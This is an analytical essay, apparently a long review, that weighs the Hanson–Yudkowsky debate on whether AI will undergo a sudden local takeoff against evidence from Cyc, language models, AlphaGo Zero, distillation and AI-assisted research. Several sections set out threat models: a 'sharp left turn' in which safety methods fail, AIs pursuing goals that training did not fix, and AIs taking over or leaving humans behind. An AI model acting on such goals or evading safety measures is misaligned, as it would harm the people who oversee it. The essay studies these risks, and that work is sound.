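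Hanson found this plausible. He agreed with Lenat that AI researchers had been too willing to start every project from scratch instead of pooling what their programs knew. If knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, he argued, any serious AI project would want to import Cyc's knowledge, and an intelligence explosion driven by architecture would be less likely. But after 24 years Cyc seemed to contain only a small fraction of common sense, so Hanson saw little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

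Yudkowsky thought Cyc consisted almost entirely of "fake knowledge". He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol to test what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but he thought it would contain no knowledge of the real world. He added that you could train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" without teaching it anything about France.

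Hanson replied that people would do badly on this test too, since nobody could hold a conversation if random symbols replaced every word they spoke or heard. He thought researchers should start with whichever weak ability was most likely to lead to stronger ones, which might or might not be answering encyclopedia questions.

### Learning from human text

Large language models get knowledge from text without anyone entering facts by hand. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's billions of numerical weights to make the correct token more probable. Storing the name of the French capital helps a model predict the word after "The capital of France is", and being able to follow a proof helps it predict the last line.

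Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read them all.

Yudkowsky was right that typing in sentences was a poor way to give a machine knowledge, and that a general learning method could do much better. Hanson was right that serious AI projects would import an enormous amount of existing knowledge, though they took it from the web rather than from Cyc. A language model trained on random characters instead would be useless. Lenat seems to have had the order backwards, since language models learned to read without first being given hand-coded common sense.

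Language models also cast doubt on Yudkowsky's test. A computer treats each token as an arbitrary number, so developers could renumber all the tokens before training and the model would learn the same patterns. Its answers would look like gibberish to anyone without the key to the new numbering, much as Hanson had said a person's answers would. A program can evidently get useful knowledge from the relationships among symbols if it has enough text and learns those relationships itself.

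In 2008 Yudkowsky used the term "resource overhang" for a large stock of resources that someone can take all at once after finding a way to access it. Human text was such an overhang, but several companies began using it within a few years of each other. The text was mostly public, and training on it made their models far more capable without putting any one company too far ahead for the others to catch up.

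Current models also learn inefficiently. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, about a hundred-thousandth of the text used to train Llama 3. The comparison is rough because children also learn by seeing and touching, but it suggests that architectures could improve a lot. An AI that learned as efficiently as a child could get far more from scarce material, such as one laboratory's notebooks.

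### Go without human games

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. An earlier version had studied games between strong human players before it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat that earlier version 100 games to none.

Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search program uses this output to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to better match the moves the search chose and the actual results of the games. The improved network guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

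Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the program's success as evidence against Hanson. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind got a stronger program by discarding all of it. The new design was also simpler, with one network in place of two, and DeepMind had not needed an economy of suppliers to provide specialised parts. Within about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky said he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

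Yudkowsky expected people to object that Go is a closed system, while the real world contains facts that are hard to discover. He answered that people already know many of those facts and learn them from each other, so an AI might learn them quickly too. If Hanson's side was relying on AI being unable to do this, Yudkowsky wanted them to write the assumption down and watch for signs that it was false.

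Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like the methods computers use to sort lists or fit a line to data. Programmers have many such tools but still solve most problems with complicated combinations of them. He had never claimed that all the simple tools were known. He doubted that finding the last one would let its inventors outgrow the world, and he thought the complexity of the strongest broad systems would be better evidence.

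AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a program can learn without human data when it can generate its own. In three days it played about 4.9 million games, which would take a person more than 1,300 years at ten games a day. It could do this because a computer can simulate Go perfectly with very little computation, but nobody has a comparable simulator for running a hospital.

Researchers have since used similar methods outside games. In 2024, Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced AlphaGeometry, whose language model learned entirely from about 100 million computer-generated examples. The system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that improved its reasoning by attempting problems and receiving rewards for correct answers, with no human-written solutions to imitate.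 Its accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

But DeepSeek started with a model trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens, so R1-Zero got its broad knowledge from people and then improved through practice. Such practice is easiest to arrange in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check thousands of answers quickly. It is much harder in diplomacy, because nobody can quickly grade large numbers of attempted treaties.

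### Was culture a one-time gain?

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human culture took off for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many subjects and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often cite humans, whose brains evolved slowly but who then began to make very rapid progress.

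Pope points out that nearly everything an animal learns dies with it. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years, while natural selection makes one update per generation. Even if people passed on only a ten-thousandth of what they learned, he calculates, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. This assumes that one update in one brain is worth about as much as one generation of natural selection, so the figure is very rough. But culture is clearly much faster than genetic evolution, and progress would have jumped once people could pass on a useful amount of what they learned, even if their brains were improving smoothly.

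In Pope's view, AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. Evolution in effect ran billions of steps of learning and then deleted the results, whereas developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the resulting model. They train each new model from scratch, but each uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the old work would help comparatively little. Pope's account fits Hanson's view that culture was a gain humans could make only once, and implies that AI already has most of that gain.

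Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AI systems might speed up AI research, or they might look for the training data they need, for example by running and analysing biology experiments much faster than human scientists. He expects either to cause a smaller jump than culture did. That expectation doesn't follow from his account of evolution, though, because many fast copies of a good AI researcher could cause a large acceleration even if human history has no precedent for it.

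Jan Kulveit disputes the history in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*. He points out that animals already pass things on without genes, through teaching, imitation and changes to their surroundings such as beaver dams. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. He finds it odd that animals would not have evolved to pass on more knowledge if doing so were so valuable.

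Kulveit suggests that culture may instead have become a new kind of search, which found advantages such as fire, symbolic communication and trade as ideas spread from brain to brain. A small trigger could then have had a very large effect. He imagines a fantasy world in which anyone who repeats the right 128 bits can cast a useful spell. People there might have been able to pass on far more than 128 bits for ages without finding the right ones. We don't know whether culture began in a similar way, so he thinks we can't rule out a sudden jump in AI.

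A commenter on Kulveit's post objected that without symbolic language, none of these animal channels can carry much general knowledge about the world. Macaques, the monkeys in which scientists discovered mirror neurons, are also poor imitators, so the opportunity may have been less available than Kulveit suggests. But Kulveit is right that nobody knows enough about the origins of culture to be as confident as Pope is.

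Kulveit also thinks AI learning is still very wasteful. His example is that a user could explain something new to GPT-4, open a new chat and find that the model had not retained it. Developers have since added notes that a chatbot can consult later, but these are a limited substitute for learning a skill. If models work out useful things in millions of conversations and most of that is lost, AI still has some of the waste that Pope attributes to evolution.

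Some critics accept Pope's account of human history but still expect a jump in AI capabilities. The first people with modern brains had to wait hundreds of thousands of years for science because nobody had yet produced the knowledge it needed. That knowledge now exists, and an AI with a much better design could use all of it at once, so its rise might be more sudden than ours.

How much it gained would depend on how much current models miss in the same material. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked Raynaud's disease, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, with thick blood. Other papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner, but the two groups of researchers didn't cite each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. The literature may contain many more such connections, but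 nobody knows how many of them current models would miss.

### Culture among machines

Jonathan Cook and colleagues (2024) tested whether artificial agents could build on their predecessors' work. In simple tasks, such as finding a short route between several points, each generation could watch the previous one but also had to learn by itself. The agents improved over the generations and did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime, possibly because a network can get stuck in behavior it learned early in training, while a new one can learn from its predecessor without inheriting that behavior.

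AI systems can also get worse by learning from earlier ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before, and found that the models lost rare information and eventually produced nonsense. This resembles Henrich's account of Tasmania, where small copying errors added up over generations. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models could avoid the decline if each generation also trained on the original human text. AI systems can therefore accumulate knowledge from one another, but they need a way to preserve or check what they pass on.

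*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, 2025) compares language models with writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have gathered, usually in a simplified form. A market price, for instance, summarises what many buyers and sellers know without showing why it is high. On this view, a language model is more like a library that can rewrite and combine its books on request than like a new mind.

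Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy had earlier asked children aged three to seven and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base to trace. The children usually chose the teapot, and the language models of 2023 chose it less often. Those models are now well out of date, but the test distinguishes knowing which things usually go together from seeing a new use for one of them.

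If language models are mainly a cultural technology, like the printing press, they should increase the power of everyone who uses them, as Hanson would expect. The comparison fits their training on human text better than what developers do afterwards, because language models can improve their answers by attempting mathematics problems and can carry out plans, which a printing press can't do. Even so, most of what R1-Zero had learned before it began practising on such problems came from human culture.

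### What an AI can't download

Much of what civilization knows has never been written down. In 1966 Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge tacit. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins reported that none of the British laboratories he studied had managed to build a new type of gas laser from published instructions alone. The successful teams had contact with people who had already built one.

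Sometimes even the experts don't know everything their methods depend on. In the 2000s the US government tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. Engineers worked from the surviving records, but the new material was faulty. They later discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed. The original workers hadn't known it mattered, so an AI could have read all their notes without finding the answer there.

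Tacit knowledge would slow an AI less if machines could learn it by practice. A company can copy one robot's trained network into every identical robot, whereas a surgeon's students each have to develop the skill themselves. The first robot might learn slowly, but all the others could have the skill the day it finished.

Trade secrets and failed experiments rarely appear in public either. An AI company whose systems work inside thousands of other firms might learn some of them, if its contracts allowed. Unlike the web, this knowledge could be available to only one company, so it is a more likely source of a lasting lead.

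Some facts, like the results of clinical trials, can't be known until someone runs an experiment. A better mind could choose more informative experiments, run more of them at once, and perhaps find ways to speed them up. Wheat breeders, for example, can now grow up to six generations of spring wheat a year under extended artificial light.

Institutions are even harder to copy. Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-Francois Richard (2003) studied 49 countries and found that imported laws worked less well where people had not adapted them or were unfamiliar with them. An AI could read every commercial code without gaining a court's authority or a supplier's trust. If it could act through existing companies, it might not need its own institutions, but it would then depend on people who could refuse to cooperate.

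### Copying a whole brain

A brain emulation would include the person's tacit skills, which is why Hanson makes an exception for it. He concedes that a group might leap ahead if it got an emulation right when computing was already cheap. The group would have to scan a brain in enough detail and model how its cells respond to signals, but it wouldn't have to discover how the person learned to ride a bicycle or put that skill into words.

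A brain emulation need not be an exact copy. In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, Hanson points out that people on moderate doses of drugs can still do most of their work. An emulation that worked about as well as a mildly drugged brain could therefore replace people in most of the economy. The technology writer Tim Lee thought Hanson had changed his claim. Lee remembered Hanson saying in an interview that engineers could "port" a brain to a computer without understanding it, but Hanson now seemed to be saying that they would have to work out which signals inside the brain matter.

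Even a perfect brain scan would transfer only what one person knew. An emulated surgeon wouldn't know how to make computer chips. To cover more fields, a project would have to scan many people with different skills or give its emulations time to study.

In November 2008, Hanson described how a race to build brain emulations might go. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and he expected most of them to fail within a decade. He couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The first emulations might also cost too much to sell. After engineers made them cheaper, a company might need months or years to get regulators' approval and persuade customers.

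Carl Shulman replied in Hanson and Yudkowsky that a year could be enough. As soon as running an emulated engineer cost less than hiring a human one, the leading project could make huge numbers of copies of its best engineers and run them at high speed. It could also choose to copy people who shared its aims, so that the copies would cooperate more closely than any ordinary cartel. Hanson expected companies to choose people for their sanity and earning power instead, and he pointed out that even twins fight. His objection about loyalty is reasonable, but Shulman's point about speed doesn't depend on the copies being loyal. A year's lead would matter much more if the leader could use it to multiply its engineering staff a thousandfold.

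At Jane Street, Yudkowsky cited Shulman's suggestion that a company whose emulations ran just 10% faster might win the entire market. Hanson answered that being a little better at one thing seldom lets a company take over everything, because products differ in many ways. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of real markets, but only because they are inefficient. He had just mentioned a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worst took ten years to go out of business.

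## Which reading fits AI progress since 2008?

In 2008 Hanson expected brain emulations to arrive before any AI that programmers had written directly. Nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has 86 billion. AI systems can now hold conversations, write software and solve hard mathematical problems. Yudkowsky expected AI to come first and was right about the order, although both men had said they were very unsure of the dates.

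They also disagreed about several other things that people can now check. The table shows what each expected between 2008 and 2011 and who has come closer so far.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will hand-coded knowledge like Cyc's be useful? | No | Probably | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI or brain emulation come first? | AI | Probably emulation | Yudkowsky |
| Will one system handle many subjects? | Yes, at human level | Only with a great mass of specific content | Mostly Yudkowsky |
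| How much will computing power matter? | Much less than algorithms | A great deal | Hanson |
| Will AI need human content? | A good design can do without much of it | Yes, a vast amount | Mostly Hanson |
| Will better methods spread between projects? | With difficulty | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will AI systems exchange what they have learned? | With difficulty, even if they share a design | Yes, as designs converge | Disputed |
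| Will progress come from a few deep insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Disputed |

Some of these questions matter much more than others, so counting rows would be a poor way to pick a winner. In 2023 Paul Christiano said it was already clear that Yudkowsky had done better on general AI designs and on how soon powerful AI might come, and that Hanson had done better on the importance of computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their products to the world.

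### Yudkowsky's threshold

Most of the table concerns AI below the level at which Yudkowsky expects an explosion. He described that level in a September 2021 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI risk research. Yudkowsky thought the mathematician John von Neumann could very likely have improved himself into a superintelligence if he could have thought at high speed, read his own source code and tested changes on copies of himself. Yudkowsky thought people noticeably less clever might manage it too. He was confident that an AI well above von Neumann's level would take off, and less sure about lower levels.

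Tallinn pictured an edge with a fall beyond it, and Yudkowsky added a slide leading up to the edge. On the slide, developers may make an AI much more capable just by training it for longer or running it on more processors. Yudkowsky made a firm prediction about the fall, but not about how fast AI would improve on the slide.

AI progress since 2008 has been gradual. Hanson expects the same economic forces to operate throughout, so each year of shared progress modestly supports his view. It counts little against Yudkowsky, who never ruled out gradual progress before an abrupt takeoff. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that this kind of reasoning can't be tested. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, which gives them a commercial interest in the answer, but the complaint has some force. If nobody can say when the abrupt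 takeoff would begin, no amount of gradual progress beforehand can count for much against it. Yudkowsky may still be right, but his case has to rest on something other than the recent record.

In another discussion from 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued about whether to expect such an edge. Ngo thought human progress had jumped because there was no other intelligent species to learn culture from. He argued that AI would develop more smoothly because people would fill in whatever it couldn't yet do. Yudkowsky answered that a history looks simple only to people who don't know it yet. Culture was an unexpected threshold in human history, so he expected AI development to have some too.

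Yudkowsky agreed with part of Ngo's argument. He expected early AI systems to add one ability at a time to industries that otherwise ran on human labour, and companies to take the profits without attempting anything more ambitious. He therefore thought AI would have little effect on total economic output until it was powerful enough to bypass the human economy. This prediction is hard to test because a small effect on output would also fit Hanson's view in 2023 that AI still had a long way to go before it mattered much economically.

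### General systems and large computers

The generality of modern AI is the best evidence for Yudkowsky's view. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, only to predict text, yet it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs. Someone who shared Hanson's admiration for Cyc would have expected that breadth to require a lot of separate engineering. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's view than his own view was. He recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". That remark doesn't seem to appear in their collected debate, but he did argue there that an AI with human-like skill at biological research would need abilities that carry over to many other jobs.

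He also admitted to being surprised, telling Tallinn that deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) had scaled and generalised "much faster and earlier" than the picture he had presented to Hanson. He took this as a warning that reality can be more extreme than the part of his argument he feels sure of, so an AI might take off at a lower level than he could confidently defend. He didn't see it as support for Hanson's position.

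Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had predicted between 2008 and 2015 what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence, and Yudkowsky couldn't think of anything in particular. He thought GPT-3 was some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who had made something closer to an advance prediction. Yudkowsky was right that a general design was possible, but he didn't foresee that developers would get so far by enlarging a fairly simple network and training it on text.

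He was further off on computing power. In 2008 he roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from that year, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". The following year, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its design came largely from the 1980s and 1990s, but its inventors trained it for about six days on two graphics cards, which let them make it much larger than earlier networks. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2022) found that the computing power used to train leading AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, a rate equal to about a thousandfold growth every five years.

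Yudkowsky's estimate could still be correct, because it concerns what an ideal programmer could do with a 2008 computer. He later attributed researchers' heavy use of computing power to their own limitations rather than to any basic fact about intelligence. But a forecast of takeoff has to account for those limitations. An AI that needs a warehouse full of chips is easier to notice than one in a basement, and its owners can't make it ten times larger overnight.

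Algorithms improved quickly as well. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) attributed most of the gain they could explain to one change, the switch from an older type of network to the transformer. They found that the switch helped much more in large training runs than in small ones.

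This result partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One architectural idea, the transformer, mattered more than a long list of refinements, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of progress. But it mattered mainly because developers had enormous computers to run it on, and Google, whose researchers invented it, published it in 2017 and gained no lasting lead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later described the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as the result of many small improvements, so the balance between large and small insights may also change as a technology matures.

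Christiano conceded Hanson's point about human content, because the AI systems closest to being useful in 2023 relied heavily on imitating people. The evidence from games is more mixed. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, began by copying human matches. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 the same year, learned by playing against itself. Both games involve hidden information and long plans, so AlphaGo Zero's ability to learn without human examples wasn't unique to Go. However, no company has built a general assistant that way.

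### Can AI systems share what they learn?

Hanson correctly predicted in 2008 that the many incompatible AI designs of the time would converge. Most leading language models are transformers, and developers use versions of the same design for images, speech and video. An improvement to transformers can therefore help nearly everyone in the field.

It is harder to judge whether systems can pass on what they have *learned*, though in some cases they plainly can. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues (2022) further trained several copies of one image-recognition model, each with different settings, and then averaged the copies' numerical weights. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best single copy. Developers can also connect a language model to a separately trained vision model with fairly little extra training.

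But averaging works only because the copies start from the same trained model. Two companies' language models don't, so nobody can make a better one by averaging them. Christiano therefore sided with Yudkowsky on this question. He thought developers mostly retrained their systems from scratch and reused very little, which he thought would be very surprising if Hanson were right. Others have suggested that developers seldom combine language models because the models are trained on much the same text, so combining them would add little.

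Developers can transfer knowledge more crudely by training one model on another's answers. In 2023 a group at Stanford University made a small open model follow instructions much better by training it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600. In 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its reasoning model R1, to train smaller models, including some from Meta and Alibaba. DeepSeek reported that one of these scored 73% on an American mathematics competition, while a model of the same size and origin scored only 47% after practising by trial and error, as R1-Zero had.

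Yudkowsky was right that two networks' internal concepts are hard to match up. But a student network can learn from a teacher network's answers without access to its concepts, just as a human pupil can learn without access to her teacher's brain. Even beyond the threshold, rivals can learn from a self-improving AI if it sells its answers, whereas an AI that stays inside one company leaks much less knowledge this way.

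### How long do leads last?

The leading AI company has changed several times so far. If one project were already pulling away from the rest, the same company should have stayed in front and its lead should have grown. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, versions of GPT-4 held first place from the spring of 2023 until March 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook them. OpenAI and Google each held first place later that year, and Elon Musk's xAI took it in February 2025. The website measures which answers people prefer, which is at best a rough guide to ability, but other tests also showed several companies close together.

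OpenAI had tried to protect its lead. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training method, and gave competition as one of its reasons. Rivals still caught up in about a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, and hid its full reasoning from users, again partly for competitive reasons. A little over four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published its method. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 slightly outscored o1 on the mathematics competition.

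Open models, which anyone can download and run, give another measure of how far knowledge has spread. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in November 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by five to twenty-two months, depending on the test. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average gap at about three months. The two estimates use different methods, so the gap may not have shrunk by that much.

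If ability doubles every six months, then by the earlier formula a three-month lag makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its followers, and a one-year lag makes it four times as capable. Neither lead is close to a local takeoff. But the record since 2023 is better evidence about how quickly ideas spread than about how large a lead would be if ability doubled within weeks.

The lag may not stay the same either. Ideas have spread through publications, departing staff and models' answers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, for example. Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, but it was on public file-sharing sites about a week later. Companies can limit some of this spread by publishing less, tightening security and keeping their best models for internal use. They may already be further ahead than their public releases suggest.

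The AI industry also has many of the features that Hanson said would keep firms at similar levels. Its leading companies sell to the public, buy chips from the same few suppliers and have partly overlapping investors. Google and Amazon, for example, both own stakes in Anthropic. But only a handful of companies can pay for the largest training runs, so there are fewer independent competitors than his comparison with Silicon Valley software companies might suggest, and it would take fewer failures or mergers to leave one firm alone in the lead.

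### AI in AI research

Yudkowsky's scenario requires AI to improve AI, and this has begun. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests the changes automatically and builds on the best ones. Google reports that AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Gemini models proposed the changes, so the AI was helping to improve its own successors. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of a certain kind in 48 steps, one fewer than the best general method since 1969.

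In his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that an AI might rearrange existing arguments well enough to hold its own against an economics professor and still be unable to do science. He considered GPT-3 "Not Science Yet". AlphaEvolve, which has a language model at its core, found a new mathematical result, so the gap between fluent text and discovery was smaller than he had implied. He could fairly reply that AlphaEvolve depended on automatic tests to reject thousands of bad ideas, and that science seldom has such tests.

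Hanson would also expect AI companies to use their own tools, as every software company does. The loop matters to the dispute only if it greatly speeds up research, which is difficult to measure. Joel Becker and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation METR, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is a good reason to be careful with AI companies' own estimates of how much their systems help them.

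The share of research that AI does is also easy to misread. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. It goes a third faster if AI does a quarter of the work, twice as fast at half, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%.

This calculation shows how Ngo and Yudkowsky could both be right. While people still do part of the work, they limit the pace and progress looks smooth. As AI takes over the last parts, the pace can rise sharply. The calculation ignores the time that experiments take, which would limit the rise. It also assumes that the last parts are no harder than the rest, although AI will presumably take over the easiest parts first.

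Even full automation might not start an explosion. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) modelled what would follow using *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research, and better software means proportionally more of it, total research *I* grows according to d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*r*. As in the equations Yudkowsky used, growth is exponential when *r* is 1, faster when *r* is higher and slower when *r* is lower. Davidson and Houlden considered values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.

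That range covers both a fizzle and an explosion. Extra thinking may also help less than the model implies if researchers are already short of computers to run experiments on. And *r* doesn't measure locality, since several companies could have the same high value and race ahead together. Yudkowsky's view on locality would gain support if one company used its AI to do research so much faster than its rivals that its lead, measured in months, began to grow. That could happen before or after the threshold he has in mind, and it would be much better evidence than the share of code or experiments that any company assigns to AI.

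### Yudkowsky since 2023

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* for governments to shut down large AI training runs indefinitely and worldwide. He proposed capping the computing power anyone could use for training and lowering the cap as algorithms improved. A cap makes sense only if dangerous AI will need a lot of hardware for some time, which is a big change from when he imagined a mind on a desktop. Lowering the cap fits his older view that better algorithms will eventually make that hardware unnecessary.

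Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes the book's central claim: if the major AI companies succeed in building AI "smarter than humans at everything", all life on Earth will end. The book's illustrative story begins at a large company with a vast number of chips, not with a small team in a basement.

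Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly about what AIs will want. Natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, and people went on to invent sucralose, a sweetener with no energy in it. That would have been hard to predict from the selection alone. They argue that, in the same way, training an AI to be helpful won't determine what it wants once it has the power to get it. They think very few of the preferences an AI could end up with would lead to a future full of happy, free people, so the ones it does end up with almost certainly won't.

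This argument doesn't require a local takeoff. If none of the AIs cares about people, it hardly matters whether there is one AI or a thousand, unless they keep each other in check in a way that happens to protect humans. Yudkowsky had already said in 2008 that AIs as a group might leave humans behind even if no AI left the others behind. His conclusion could therefore be right even if Hanson is entirely right about locality, but it still depends on AI becoming far more powerful than people.

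### Hanson since 2023

Hanson still thinks a local takeoff very unlikely. In 2023 he told the podcaster Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, that the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world was less than 1%. His reason is mostly historical. Any one innovation has usually made a modest difference to one region or industry, so he would be very surprised if a little-noticed venture outgrew the world before anyone could react. He considers companies superintelligent already, since they can do far more than any individual. They also improve themselves, but slowly and in competition with others.

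He also made an argument about investment. People put money wherever they expect it to bring the most improvement, until an extra dollar earns about the same everywhere, allowing for risk. If making a system more intelligent were a vastly better investment than anything else, he would expect investors to have noticed. This is a fair objection to the idea that a neglected project could find easy gains that everyone else had missed. But investors need some way to estimate returns, and they have no track record to use for a threshold that nobody has crossed.

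Some of what he said that year has held up poorly. He told Hanania that nearly all useful computer systems were specialised tools, not general agents with goals, but companies have since worked hard to sell general agents. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he predicted that brain emulations, once they existed, might long remain cheaper than AI for many important tasks. His main forecast there has held up better. He expected rapid but mostly gradual change, in which the best AI in each area would have "many similarly able competitors".

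Hanson has also become less specific about the next growth mode. In 2008 he wrote that the economy might double every week to month. A 2023 post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* describes a decade-long transition, roughly, some time in the next few centuries, after which the economy might double "every few months or faster". A doubling time of a few months agrees better with the speed-ups he gave in 2008.

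Hanson doesn't expect a comfortable future for people who want their descendants to share their values. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argued that cultures change roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that both will probably change more than fifty times faster within a century or so. If so, human descendants would soon have very different values even without AI, and more power than the older generation. He thinks a single AI that takes over would be worse than such descendants mainly because it would be less likely to respect the property of the people it replaced.

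In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) made much the same objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, complaining that their argument proves too much. If nobody can predict what minds will want after they have changed, and powerful minds kill those who are in their way, we should also fear any human descendants who change. He thinks training probably reveals something about later behaviour, and that people might have a long time to watch how AIs behave and reward the ones they like. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares worry less about human descendants because they think culture matters little compared with DNA. If so, this is the old disagreement about content and architecture, applied to values instead of power. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people from very different cultures still have similar brains, which make them love their children and feel pain, and that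 AIs won't inherit such brains.

The largest change in Hanson's thinking comes from his work on what he calls cultural drift. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by a long-time reader, describes how his writing became more pessimistic after years of optimism. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson calls cultural evolution "humanity's superpower" and says we may have broken it. For most of history there were many separate cultures, and those with harmful norms tended to shrink or disappear. Now there are fewer distinct cultures, poverty and war eliminate them less often, and their norms change faster. He thinks harmful changes in norms can therefore go uncorrected. He blames this for falling birth rates, which he expects to shrink the population and eventually bring innovation almost to a halt. He estimates that the world has a little over half a century of progress left, measured at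 past rates.

This follows from his reading of history. If human power comes from many people accumulating knowledge, fewer people and worse norms will weaken it, however good their brains are. But this forecast undermines his confidence that the next growth mode will arrive on time. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he thought it too early to put much effort into AI risk and expected human-level AI to be at least a century away. If that estimate and his forecast of a stall were both right, innovation would stall before human-level AI arrived.

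He now describes AI as a possible rescue, because digital minds could replace the missing people and would compete fiercely enough to weed out harmful norms. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he is "a bit more optimistic" that this could work if human-level AI or emulations come before civilization declines, because people seem more willing to let markets shape AIs than their own families and governments. *The End of Culture* suggests that drift might end soon after AIs replace humans throughout the economy. He worries that people will prevent this, either by giving AIs too many protections or by forcing them to keep human values, and he considers such delays a drawback of AI safety work.

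A reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* asked why people should want AI cultures to become better adapted, when the obvious adaptation would be to do without people. Hanson is more willing than most to accept that outcome because he regards AIs as humanity's descendants. He also writes in *AI is Acceleration* that recent events "haven't actually taught us that much more" about AI's effects on society, and that most worries about AI are about a future that was coming anyway.
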